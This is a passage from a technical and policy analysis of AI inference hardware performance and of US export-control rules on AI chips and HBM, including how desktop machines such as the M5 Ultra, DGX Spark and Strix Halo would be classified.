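Quantization can also add work, because the GPU often has to convert 4-bit weights to a longer format before it can multiply them. *Profiling Large Language Model Inference on Apple Silicon* (2025) found that at very low precision this conversion can limit speed more than bandwidth does, and that a 2-bit model can run faster than a 1-bit one. Prefill can slow down too. On the Spark, the 4-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B generated answers about 50% faster than the 8-bit version but processed prompts 43% more slowly. Bhimani and colleagues suspect the conversion caused this slowdown, but that remains unproven because a mixture-of-experts model gained from 4 bits with the same software method.

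This fixed overhead matters more on a machine with more bandwidth, because the machine spends less of its time reading weights. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) tested a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. Going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights would double the speed if reading weights were the only limit, but it raised the speed by 64% on the M2 Pro and by only 20% on the M3 Ultra, which has about four times the bandwidth.

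For the same reason, twice the bandwidth rarely gives twice the speed. The M4 Max has 546 GB/s, 2 times as much as the GB10 and 2.1 times as much as Strix Halo. In tests by Tom's Hardware, all with 4-bit models, it was ahead by these factors:

| Model | M4 Max compared with GB10 | M4 Max compared with Strix Halo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, dense | 1.8 | 2.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | about 1.25 | about 1.25 |

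By these figures, Strix Halo ran gpt-oss-120b at about 94% of the GB10's speed, which is also the ratio of their bandwidths. On Gemma it ran at only about 80% of the GB10's speed, so it must have used its bandwidth less efficiently. The GB10 was much faster in prefill.

Software can make as much difference as hardware. On the same M5 Pro, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B produced 63 tokens per second with llama.cpp and 111 with the software from Waschkowski and colleagues. They work for the company that makes that software, but Apple's free software, MLX, reached 102, so most of the gap comes from llama.cpp being slow on that model. The three programs were much closer on the larger dense models, because all of them were near the limit of the memory bandwidth.

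The decode ceiling is therefore a good estimate of speed for a dense model and a loose upper limit for a mixture-of-experts model. A planning estimate would be about 80% of the ceiling for a well-supported dense model and a third to a half for a mixture-of-experts model at 4 bits.

### Many users at once

Data centers batch requests from many users, so a chip's total output can go far above the single-user ceiling.

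An H100 takes about 10 milliseconds to read the 35 GB of the dense 70-billion-parameter model and about 0.14 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. The chip can therefore produce tokens for about 75 users in one pass before arithmetic becomes the limit, if their caches fit in the remaining 45 GB. Its total output would then be around 7,100 tokens per second, compared with 96 for a single user.

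The M3 Ultra gains much less from batching than the H100. It needs 43 milliseconds to read the weights and 5.4 milliseconds for each token's arithmetic, so it reaches its limit at about eight users and 190 tokens per second. The H100 is about 4 times as fast with one user and about 38 times as fast with many. The M5 Ultra, at its estimated 112 trillion operations per second, would reduce the H100's lead with many users to about 9 times.

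Batching produces gains of this size on real servers. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) lists a server with eight H100s running the dense Llama 3.1 405B at 8 bits. With many users and with prompts and answers of 128 tokens each, it produced 3,732 tokens per second. The eight chips' combined bandwidth of 26,800 GB/s limits a single user to 66 tokens per second, so batching raised output at least 56-fold. With prompts and answers of 2,048 tokens each, output fell to 2,140 tokens per second.

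Unified-memory machines can batch too. On the Spark, Bhimani and colleagues raised total output by a factor of 3.7 to 15 by serving 64 users at once instead of one, but each user waited longer. With Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits, a single user got about 13 tokens per second, while each of 64 users got about 2.

The gain from serving several users at once also depends on the software. *SiliconBench* (2026) ran a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on a Spark using vLLM, which is designed for servers, and llama.cpp. On chat tasks, vLLM produced 7.7 times as much output with 16 users as with one, while llama.cpp only doubled its output. On tasks for AI agents, vLLM produced 4.3 times as much and llama.cpp 1.4 times as much.

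Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches, because different users' tokens go to different experts. DeepSeek-R1 sends each token to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer. If the choices were random, 16 users would together need about 40% of the experts. The chip would read nearly 13 times as much expert data as for one user to produce 16 times as many tokens, which saves little per token. With 256 users, it would read nearly all the experts, 32 times as much as for one user, but produce 256 times as many tokens. A large AI service will often have 256 requests at the same moment, unlike an office sharing one Mac Studio.

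The design that makes a large model practical for one person on a desktop therefore also benefits a data center with many users. The desktop needs only enough bandwidth for one stream of tokens, while the data center needs enough computing speed and memory for hundreds.

### Training

Training is harder for these machines than running a finished model. Like prefill, training processes many tokens together, so it depends heavily on calculation speed, where unified-memory machines are furthest behind data-center chips. Training also takes about six operations per parameter for each token, compared with two for running the model, because the machine must also work backward through the network to calculate how to change each weight.

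Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, about the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, takes around 7 × 10²³ operations. Running constantly at full theoretical speed, a DGX Spark would need almost 230 years to do this, while a thousand H100s would need about eight days.

Memory capacity is the main strength of these machines, but a model also needs much more of it for training than for running. Training usually requires higher precision than 4 bits because each step changes the weights by tiny amounts that rounding would erase. A common method stores 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction to change it), 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages of past gradients. The 70-billion-parameter model then takes 1,120 GB, 32 times its 4-bit size. A 512 GB Mac Studio could hold at most 32 billion parameters this way,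 and that would leave no room for the intermediate results that training also has to keep.

Those results also add memory traffic, because the processor writes them out during the forward pass and reads them again during the backward pass. At the end of each step, it also reads and rewrites the weights and running averages, moving roughly 240 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model. That takes at least 0.9 seconds on Strix Halo and 0.07 seconds on an H100, though a large batch spreads that time over many tokens.

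A mixture-of-experts design reduces the arithmetic of training but not the memory, because the machine must store the gradients and averages for every expert. Training DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters would need nearly 11,000 GB of memory.

Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task, is much more practical. With LoRA, a developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, often less than 1% of the total. The original weights can stay in 4-bit form, and only the added ones need gradients and averages. Raschka's *DGX Spark and Mac Mini for Local PyTorch Development* reports that fine-tuning was already a popular topic among people discussing the DGX Spark. Adapting an 8-billion-parameter model with 10 million tokens of examples takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or a little under an hour on a Spark at full speed and perhaps a few hours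 in practice.

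## How export rules treat a finished machine

BIS considers memory bandwidth density only for memory shipped separately, so an exporter sending a complete computer to China doesn't have to calculate it. For a finished chip or computer, BIS looks mainly at how fast the processor calculates. Since 2025, it has also considered how fast some chips can read their memory, whatever the memory type.

### HBM inside a finished chip

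The HBM control does not cover a package that also contains a processor if the package's dominant function is processing. Whether such a package needs a license depends on the rules for AI chips in 3A090.a and 3A090.b. The same HBM can therefore need a license on its own but not as part of a product. For example, AMD's Radeon VII, a 2019 gaming graphics card, has four HBM2 stacks. Each would exceed the density threshold if AMD shipped it alone, but the card's processor is far too slow to fall under the AI-chip rules.

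BIS gave no formula for identifying the dominant function. Most products are easy to judge. For example, an AI chip mainly processes data, while a memory stack with a little built-in arithmetic mainly stores it. A harder case would be a cheap, weak processor packaged with a lot of HBM, which a buyer in China could try to remove and reuse. BIS could argue that the package was mainly memory, but the exporter could cite the processor as evidence that its main function was processing.

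BIS considered the existing controls on products that contain HBM enough to address the risk of diversion. An AI chip that qualifies for a license exception therefore doesn't lose it by containing HBM.

That reasoning works only if the chip rules cover the HBM-equipped chips that matter, and in December 2024 they did not cover Nvidia's H20. Nvidia designed this data-center chip for China after the United States tightened its chip rules in 2023. The H20 has only about 15% of the H200's computing speed, but it has 96 GB of HBM and 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, which is 83% of the H200's. It is therefore slow at training and prefill but fast at decode.

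In a letter of April 15, 2025, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the Biden administration "did not finish the job" when it restricted HBM but not the H20. She argued that reasoning models had increased demand for chips like the H20 because those models improve with more computation while they run. She had raised the issue in February with Josh Hawley, a Republican senator. She cited industry reports that Chinese technology companies had ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s, or more than a million chips.

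A million H20s would contain 96 million GB of HBM. That equals six million 16 GB stacks, nearly half of the 13 million stacks that SemiAnalysis estimated China had acquired before the HBM control.

Warren's objection is strong if the aim is to limit how much AI China can run. BIS's exclusion makes more sense for the narrower aim of slowing China's own chip production, because the HBM in an H20 is attached to a processor that Nvidia deliberately slowed down, and Huawei can't easily move that memory to an Ascend.

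### How BIS measures a processor

BIS scores a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillions of multiply-accumulate operations a chip performs per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Manufacturers usually count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. For most chips, TPP is therefore the advertised trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length.

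A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion at 8 bits. Many chips double their speed when the bit length is halved, so multiplying speed by bit length keeps a manufacturer from changing the score much by quoting a different format. If the formats give different scores, the highest one counts.

The exporter adds up the peak scores of all the chip's processing units. These scores use the speed for dense calculations, even if the manufacturer advertises a higher speed for sparse ones, in which the chip skips some zeros. For recent Nvidia chips, the sparse figure is often double the dense one.

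The second measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

The applicable area used to calculate performance density includes all the chip's logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind in modern processors. Performance density covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. It is separate from the memory bandwidth density in the HBM rule.

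The Bureau of Industry and Security set these thresholds:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to less than 4,800 | 1.6 to less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to less than 5.92 |

The H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold in the third row. Its die covers about 814 mm², which gives it a performance density of 2.9, just below the 3.2 threshold in the fourth row. Its memory bandwidth made no difference, because neither paragraph contains a memory threshold.

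### Chips that aren't for data centers

BIS treats chips more leniently if they are not designed or marketed for data centers. If such a chip has a TPP below 4,800, neither 3A090.a nor 3A090.b applies, however high its performance density. At 4,800 or more, 3A090.a applies, but the exporter may be able to use a license exception. For China, that exception is Notified Advanced Computing, which requires the exporter to notify BIS before shipping.

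3A090.a can cover even a gaming card. Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers and sparsity. The dense speed is half that, or 1,676 trillion, and multiplying 1,676 by four bits gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 6,700, above the threshold of 4,800. For China, Nvidia made the RTX 5090D, which it advertises at 2,375 trillion operations per second. Its TPP of 4,750 is just below the threshold.

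The RTX 5090D has a performance density of about 6.3, based on a die area of 750 mm². If Nvidia sold the same chip for data centers, it would fall under 3A090.a. The chip's classification therefore depends on its intended use, although a buyer could install gaming cards in a data center.

### From the chip to the computer

A separate entry, 4A090, covers computers and circuit boards that contain a chip controlled by 3A090. A commenter asked BIS to exempt civilian computers with only one such chip. BIS refused in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) because exporters could then have avoided the chip control by putting the chip inside a larger product.

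The commenter's proposal would have mattered for a machine like Nvidia's DGX Station, the desktop computer with about 250 GB of HBM. Its main processor has a TPP of at least 40,000 by Nvidia's advertised figures, which puts the processor under 3A090.a and therefore the whole computer under 4A090.

BIS applies 4A090 only to general-purpose computers. It gave DNA sequencers and network security appliances as examples of products it classifies elsewhere. Exporters should first classify such a device without considering the AI chip inside. BIS uses paragraphs ending in .z to apply the chip controls to computers and other products that belong in different entries, such as those for encryption. A computer falls in a .z paragraph only if its processor meets the chip thresholds, even if it contains HBM above the density threshold.

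Adding more chips doesn't change the classification either, because BIS bases 3A090 and 4A090 on the performance of a single chip. Four connected Mac Studios might together exceed a TPP of 4,800, but an exporter would still classify each by its own processor.

An older entry, 4A003, adds up the performance of several processors. It uses adjusted peak performance, a measure based on 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations often need but language models don't. In 2023, BIS raised the limit from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops, or trillions of 64-bit operations per second, adjusted for the type of processor. Strix Halo's sixteen CPU cores perform only about 2.6 trillion of these operations per second, so desktop AI machines are far below the limit.

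### The April 2025 letters

BIS can also require a license by writing directly to a company, as it did in April 2025, before Warren sent her letter. The government told Nvidia on April 9 that exports of the H20 to China needed a license, and on April 14 that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China*. Nvidia expected a charge of $5.5 billion. AMD faced a similar restriction on its MI308 chip and expected to lose $800 million.

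The letters aren't public, but the Financial Times reported what Intel told its clients about the new limits. According to TrendForce, Intel said that an AI chip needed a license for China if it reached any one of these thresholds:

- 1,400 GB/s of DRAM bandwidth
- 1,100 GB/s of input-output bandwidth, the speed of its connections to other devices
- 1,700 GB/s for the two combined

A chip can exceed the combined limit while staying below both separate limits. For example, a chip with 1,300 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 500 GB/s of input-output bandwidth would require a license because its total is 1,800 GB/s. The H20's memory bandwidth is almost three times the memory limit.

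A limit on DRAM bandwidth can also cover GDDR. The original RTX 5090D has 1,792 GB/s of GDDR7 bandwidth, well above the reported limit of 1,400 GB/s. In August 2025, Nvidia introduced the RTX 5090D V2, which kept the same computing speed but reduced the memory from 32 GB to 24 GB and the bus from 512 bits to 384. At 28 gigabits per second per connection, its bandwidth is 1,344 GB/s, 4% below the reported limit. The card's PCIe connection adds about 128 GB/s, counting both directions, for a total of about 1,472 GB/s, which is also below the combined limit of 1,700 GB/s.

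Nvidia's choice of bandwidth suggests that it understood the limit to include GDDR, though only the letters could confirm this. Having a quarter less memory and bandwidth makes the card worse for running language models, so an export measure that applies regardless of memory type has probably already affected a product without HBM.

### Total DRAM bandwidth in the January 2026 rule

*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) defines total DRAM bandwidth as the combined bandwidth, in GB/s, between a chip and all its DRAM, whether or not the memory is in the same package. BIS names HBM and GDDR as examples. The definition also covers LPDDR, because LPDDR is DRAM.

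Memory counts toward a chip's total DRAM bandwidth wherever it is located, unless the chip reaches it through a link that already counts toward interconnect bandwidth. The exporter must count each such link only once, so a company can't lower the combined score by moving memory to another board. Interconnect bandwidth covers all the chip's inputs and outputs in both directions, except its links to other chips in the same package.

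For exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, BIS reviews a license application case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Applications for chips that reach either limit still face a presumption of denial.

BIS names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, so it is well within both limits. The MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's B200 has a bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s, which alone would disqualify it.

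The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Total shipments to China and Macau, measured by TPP, can't exceed half the amount shipped to US customers for use in the United States. If US customers have received a million H200s, for example, Nvidia could send up to 500,000 to China. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment.

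These conditions apply only to exports from the United States. If a company sends the same chip to China from another country, BIS keeps the presumption of denial. The applicant must also report the chip's interconnect bandwidth, the capacity of any DRAM in its package and its peak power use, but BIS has set no limits on these.

Higher memory bandwidth can therefore make a license harder to get under the January rule, but it doesn't make a license necessary. A desktop chip that is outside 3A090 stays outside even if its total DRAM bandwidth exceeds 6,500 GB/s, unless its maker has received a letter that covers it.

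### What changed in November 2026

In its summary of the rule that took effect on November 19, the Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't list any change to the TPP or performance density thresholds.

BIS added a license requirement for controlled chips and computers that an exporter knows will go to a data center serving companies based in China or another D:5 country. The requirement applies wherever the data center is located if it gives those companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total, about as much as 760 H200s provide. Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centers count together. A data center may also need a license if it changes its customers after receiving the chips. BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

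This closed much of a long-standing gap. BIS had concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network wasn't an export, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore rent access to chips abroad that it couldn't import. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said it aimed to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipments.

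BIS also added license requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporter files the required reports. At the same time, BIS formally removed a worldwide license requirement dating from January 2025 that it had never enforced.

These changes apply to chips in 3A090.a and 3A090.b, computers in 4A090, and products in the related .z paragraphs, so none of them puts an ordinary desktop under export control. BIS specifically excluded separately shipped HBM from the new data-center control.

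One part of the rules for chip factories distinguishes between chips with and without HBM. When a chip manufacturer or packaging company exports an advanced processor, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is for data centers. Under the February 2025 version of 3A090.a, some companies could overcome this presumption by showing that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For a chip without HBM, the limit rose to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

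In November 2026, BIS reduced the ways to overcome the presumption for some designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. Leaving out HBM would not have helped the designer of a chip as large as Apple's M3 Max. It has 92 billion transistors, more than twice the highest limit, so the factory would need evidence from an approved or authorized designer. The presumption applies only to manufacturers and packaging companies, so it doesn't affect an exporter shipping a finished Mac.

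The table shows what each measure does.

| Measure | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth density | More than 2 GB/s per mm² | Requires a license for HBM shipped alone |
| TPP and performance density | The 3A090.a and 3A090.b thresholds | Requires a license for the chip, and for a computer that contains it |
| DRAM and input-output bandwidth, in the April 2025 letters | Reportedly 1,400, 1,100 or 1,700 GB/s combined | Requires a license for companies that received a letter |
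| TPP and total DRAM bandwidth, in the January 2026 rule | Below 21,000 and below 6,500 GB/s | Allows case-by-case review of an application |
| Total TPP that a data center supplies to D:5 companies | More than 12 million | Requires a license for controlled chips going to that data center |

### Classifying the M5 Ultra, DGX Spark and Strix Halo

None of these machines contains HBM, so the first step is to estimate the processor's TPP. The figures below are estimates from advertised speeds and approximate die areas, not official classifications.

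The M5 Ultra's GPU has a TPP of about 1,800, based on an estimated speed of 112 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. BIS requires exporters to add up all the processing units, so the Neural Engine, Apple's separate AI processor, counts too. Apple rated the M4's Neural Engine at 38 trillion operations per second. Two Neural Engines at that speed and 8 bits would add about 600, for a total of about 2,400.

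The M5 Ultra's estimated TPP of 2,400 is exactly the 3A090.b threshold, but the estimate could easily be off by 20%. If the chip's two halves total about 1,000 mm², its performance density is 2.4. A data-center chip with those scores would be on the edge of 3A090.b. The M5 Ultra is outside the entry because it is a desktop chip with a TPP well below 4,800.

This conclusion assumes that Apple didn't design the M5 Ultra for data centers. Apple sells it in a desktop computer, but has also run its AI services on servers built with its own chips since 2024. If it used the M5 Ultra in those servers, BIS might have grounds to question the exception. Apple's next chip could also fall under 3A090.a even if Apple sold it only in desktops. The M5 Ultra has about four times the AI computing speed of the M3 Ultra, and a chip twice as fast as the M5 Ultra would reach 4,800, where the exception for desktop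 chips no longer keeps a chip out of 3A090.a.

Nvidia advertises the **DGX Spark** at one quadrillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity. Without sparsity, the speed is about 500 trillion, which gives a TPP of about 2,000. Nvidia doesn't publish the die area. If it is between 338 and 625 mm², a data-center version would fall under 3A090.b, and a smaller die would put it under 3A090.a. Nvidia sells the Spark as a desktop, so the same exception applies.

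Strix Halo's GPU performs about 59 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a TPP of about 950. AMD rates the separate neural processor at 50 trillion operations per second, presumably at 8 bits, which adds 400, and the CPU adds roughly 130. The total of about 1,480 is below 1,600, the lowest threshold in either paragraph, so Strix Halo doesn't need the desktop exception, though a slightly faster successor might.

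| Machine | Estimated TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | If made for data centers | As a desktop product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 Ultra | 2,400 | 1,229 | borderline 3A090.b | outside 3A090 |
| DGX Spark | 2,000 | 273 | probably 3A090.b | outside 3A090 |
| Strix Halo | 1,480 | 256 | outside 3A090 | outside 3A090 |
| RTX 5090D V2 | 4,750 | 1,344 | 3A090.a | outside 3A090 |

Exporters then classify the whole computer. Since none of these chips falls under 3A090 as sold, the computers don't fall under 4A090. Personal computers usually fall under 5A992, an entry for mass-market products with encryption, and exporters can send them to most buyers in China without a license. Other rules still restrict sales to embargoed countries and military users.

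### When an LPDDR machine would reach the bandwidth limit

The April 2025 letters to Nvidia and AMD add another check, a reported memory bandwidth limit of 1,400 GB/s. Nvidia's DGX Spark and AMD's Strix Halo have less than a fifth of that bandwidth. Apple's M5 Ultra is only 12% below the limit, but Apple isn't among the known recipients of the letters.

A chip with the M5 Ultra's 1,024-bit bus would reach 1,400 GB/s at this data rate:

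1,400 × 8,000 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 10,940 MT/s

The M5 Ultra appears to run at 9,600 MT/s. The fastest LPDDR5X, at 10,667 MT/s, would give 1,365 GB/s, still slightly below the limit. The next standard, LPDDR6, allows up to 14,400 MT/s. It reserves about a ninth of its transfers for uses other than ordinary data, but a bus of the same width would still provide about 1,640 GB/s, which exceeds the limit. Apple could also exceed it with existing memory by making the bus wider.

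The combined limit is less of a concern for now. Six Thunderbolt 5 ports would add about 120 GB/s to the M5 Ultra's memory bandwidth, for a total of about 1,350 GB/s. The January 2026 definition of input-output bandwidth excludes the 4,400 GB/s link between the chip's two halves because both are in the same package. The letters may define it differently, and the link would far exceed the input-output limit if it counted.

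If AMD or Nvidia built an LPDDR machine with memory bandwidth above 1,400 GB/s, the letters they received from BIS could well require a license to send it to China. The reported limit covers DRAM bandwidth in general, but Intel described it as a limit for AI chips, and the exact wording might exclude a desktop processor. Apple could sell the same kind of machine without a license unless it had received a letter too. BIS would have to put the limit in its published regulations to treat all manufacturers equally.

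Large numbers of uncontrolled machines can still need a license because of their intended use. Since 2022, BIS has restricted many ordinary chips and computers, including those in 5A992, if the exporter knows they will become part of a supercomputer in China. It defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet. Around 6,700 Strix Halo machines, each performing about 30 trillion 32-bit operations per second, would reach the 32-bit threshold.

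## Whether memory type can mark AI hardware

BIS uses memory type to control HBM shipped on its own, and other measures to control finished chips. A simpler policy would treat HBM as a sign of AI hardware in general. An inspector who found HBM in a machine would know that the machine mattered, and one who found none could let it pass. That policy depends on four premises:

1. Data-center AI chips use HBM.
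2. Consumer and desk-side machines don't.
3. Machines without HBM are too limited to matter for AI governance.
4. Memory type is easy to verify and costly to change.

Nobody seems to have defended the whole argument. BIS, CSIS and AI Frontiers each support parts of it, but they were discussing whether to restrict China's supply of HBM, and the case for doing so rests on much weaker claims. Restricting HBM can slow Chinese chip production even if some AI chips don't need it and some gaming cards contain it.

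The sources also differ in how broadly they link HBM to AI chips. BIS says only that HBM is in "almost all" advanced chips meant for advanced AI data centers. CSIS describes a processor with HBM beside it as the basic blueprint for all advanced AI chips. AI Frontiers writes that every major AI chip maker uses HBM, but those companies could also sell chips without it.

None of the sources claims that consumer products never contain HBM, and BIS expects some to. CSIS comes closest to arguing that machines without HBM don't matter, because it thinks large operators can't tolerate slow memory. Epoch AI's research on consumer hardware is the main evidence against this view. AI Frontiers describes a smuggling method that is relevant to verification, but doesn't propose inspecting memory to identify AI hardware.

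### Data-center chips without HBM

Leading chip designers keep buying HBM even though it is expensive, which is good evidence that it is hard to replace in the fastest general-purpose AI chips. According to AI Frontiers, HBM first appeared in a data-center GPU in 2016, with Nvidia's Tesla P100, and now accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip. A designer who could match the performance with cheaper memory would have a strong reason to do so.

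But some data-center AI chips have used other types of memory for years. Nvidia's L40S, a data-center GPU from 2023, has 48 GB of GDDR6, and Meta's second-generation MTIA chip, which Meta uses to select advertisements and recommend posts, has LPDDR5. When BIS tightened its chip rules in October 2023, Nvidia told investors that the new rules covered the L40S, so BIS was controlling a data-center AI chip without HBM a year before it controlled HBM itself.

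Newer designs use several kinds of memory. SRAM, which Groq and Cerebras use, is part of the processor's silicon. It is much faster than DRAM but takes up far more space per bit.

| Chip | Main memory | Capacity (GB) | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm AI200 | LPDDR5X | 768 per card | on Qualcomm's product list, sales unclear |
| Intel Crescent Island | LPDDR5X | 160, with designs up to 480 | samples due in late 2026, full launch in 2027 |
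| Nvidia Rubin CPX | GDDR7 | 128 | dropped before release |
| Groq LPU, first generation | SRAM | 0.23 | in use |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | SRAM | 44 | in use |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | probably not HBM | 128 | in production |

The AI200 is the clearest example of LPDDR in a large AI system. Qualcomm offers it in racks that draw 140 kilowatts and hold 43 TB of memory, which works out to 56 cards. Two cards could hold the 4-bit weights of Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter model far too large for any Mac.

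The AI200 may not be slow either. Qualcomm (2026) lists a bandwidth of 133,000 GB/s per card for the AI250, the AI200's planned successor, and says this is 18 times the AI200's effective bandwidth. That would give the AI200 about 7,400 GB/s, compared with 4,800 GB/s for Nvidia's H200. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because "effective" bandwidth may include data that the processor reads from its own on-chip memory. At the M5 Ultra's apparent data rate, a card using only LPDDR5X would need about 6,200 data connections to reach 7,400 GB/s, six times as many as the M5 Ultra has.

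It is harder to tell how many AI200s are in use. According to Qualcomm (2025), HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, was aiming for 200 megawatts of AI200 and AI250 racks, starting in 2026. That would be about 1,400 racks and 80,000 cards if all of them were AI200s. HUMAIN is running at least some Qualcomm hardware. Qualcomm announced in August 2026 that Adobe was moving its regional data-captioning work to HUMAIN's Qualcomm accelerators, but didn't name the chip model (*Adobe Becomes First Global Software Company to Migrate AI Workloads*, 2026).

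Qualcomm's sales figures are inconclusive. The company began shipping AI processors for cloud data centers in October and expects more than $650 million in data-center revenue for the quarter, as Prior (2026) reports in *Qualcomm (NASDAQ: QCOM) Faces Its First Real Data Center Test*. But Qualcomm (2026) had said in April that its first shipments for a large cloud company would be custom chips, so most of the revenue may not come from the AI200. Even if all of it did, it would be small next to the roughly $51 billion that Nvidia's data-center business brought in during one quarter of 2025. ServerNews' *Qualcomm намерена заработать в 2029 году на чипах для ЦОД $15 млрд* (2026) calls even Qualcomm's goal of $15 billion a year by fiscal 2029 modest by the standards of its established competitors.

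Intel's Crescent Island is further from the market, with a full launch in 2027, according to TweakTown's *Intel 'Crescent Island' GPUs set to have up to 480 GB LPDDR5X* (2026). Intel (2026) describes an air-cooled 350-watt card with up to 480 GB of LPDDR5X, meant for running models in existing data centers. Intel's own version will have 160 GB, and other manufacturers can build versions with more, according to TechSpot (2026).

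Nvidia designed the Rubin CPX for prefill, which needs fast calculation much more than fast memory. *Rubin CPX*, a page of technical notes, lists its speed as 30 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, 20% more than the Rubin chip with HBM. If that figure assumes sparsity, as the notes suggest, the CPX would have had a TPP of about 60,000, more than twelve times the main export threshold, without any HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) reported that Nvidia left the chip out of its March 2026 presentation. Zuhair writes in *NVIDIA’s Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs* that the idea may return in 2028.

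The chip that took its place doesn't use HBM either. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 and planned to release a rack of Groq 3 processors in the second half of 2026, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026). The Groq processors share decode with ordinary Nvidia GPUs, an arrangement Nvidia's Ian Buck discussed in Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026). An inspector would therefore still find HBM in the same data center, though not in every rack.

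Groq and Cerebras also run services on chips without HBM. Groq serves customers around the world from a HUMAIN data center, according to Middle East AI News. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to use 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras through 2028. Chips without HBM now matter commercially, since a leading AI company was willing to depend on them for part of its service.

Huawei supplies the largest known number of data-center AI chips that probably lack HBM. Epoch AI estimates its 2026 production of one such chip, the Ascend 950PR, at 750,000, half of Huawei's total. If those chips also provide half of Huawei's computing power, they equal about 440,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's production at 23 million H100 equivalents, so the 950PR would make up a little under 2% of the two companies' combined computing power.

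That is only a rough guide to the share of new AI computing without HBM. Counting Groq, Cerebras, Qualcomm and Nvidia's own GDDR cards would raise it, while counting the HBM-based chips of Google, Amazon and AMD would lower it. The share is probably still small, so BIS's "almost all" describes the world market fairly, while CSIS's "all" is too strong. In China, the HBM control's main target, "about half" may be closer for the leading domestic designer.

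### Consumer and desk-side machines with HBM

AMD made the first graphics card with HBM in 2015 and used HBM2 in its Vega gaming cards in 2017 and the Radeon VII in 2019. The Radeon VII cost $699 and had 16 GB of HBM2 with about 1,000 GB/s of bandwidth. AMD also sold a version of the same processor for data centers as the Instinct MI50, so neither the memory nor the processor distinguished the gaming card from the data center card.

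HBM has also been used in laptops. In 2020, Apple offered the 16-inch MacBook Pro with AMD's Radeon Pro 5600M, which had 8 GB of HBM2 in two stacks and 394 GB/s of bandwidth, or 197 GB/s per stack. Assuming the 92 mm² footprint of a typical HBM2 stack, the bandwidth density is 2.1 GB/s per square millimeter, just above the export threshold for memory shipped alone.

Companies made these products years ago, when HBM was much easier to get. Current gaming cards use GDDR, and current Macs use LPDDR5X. While AI companies compete for every HBM stack, makers of gaming cards have little reason to pay for one. So the claim that consumer machines don't contain HBM is nearly true of new products. An inspector would still come across the older ones, because people resell graphics cards and laptops for many years.

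An inspector looking for HBM would stop a Radeon VII, an older card whose 16 GB can't hold a 70-billion-parameter model even at 4 bits, but would pass a 512 GB Mac Studio that can run DeepSeek-R1. Apple's M5 Ultra also has more memory bandwidth than the Radeon VII.

Nvidia's DGX Station is an exception to the rule that desk-side machines don't use HBM. But it is powerful AI hardware, so a test based on HBM would classify it correctly. A regulator could accommodate it by dropping the assumption that AI hardware is always in a data center.

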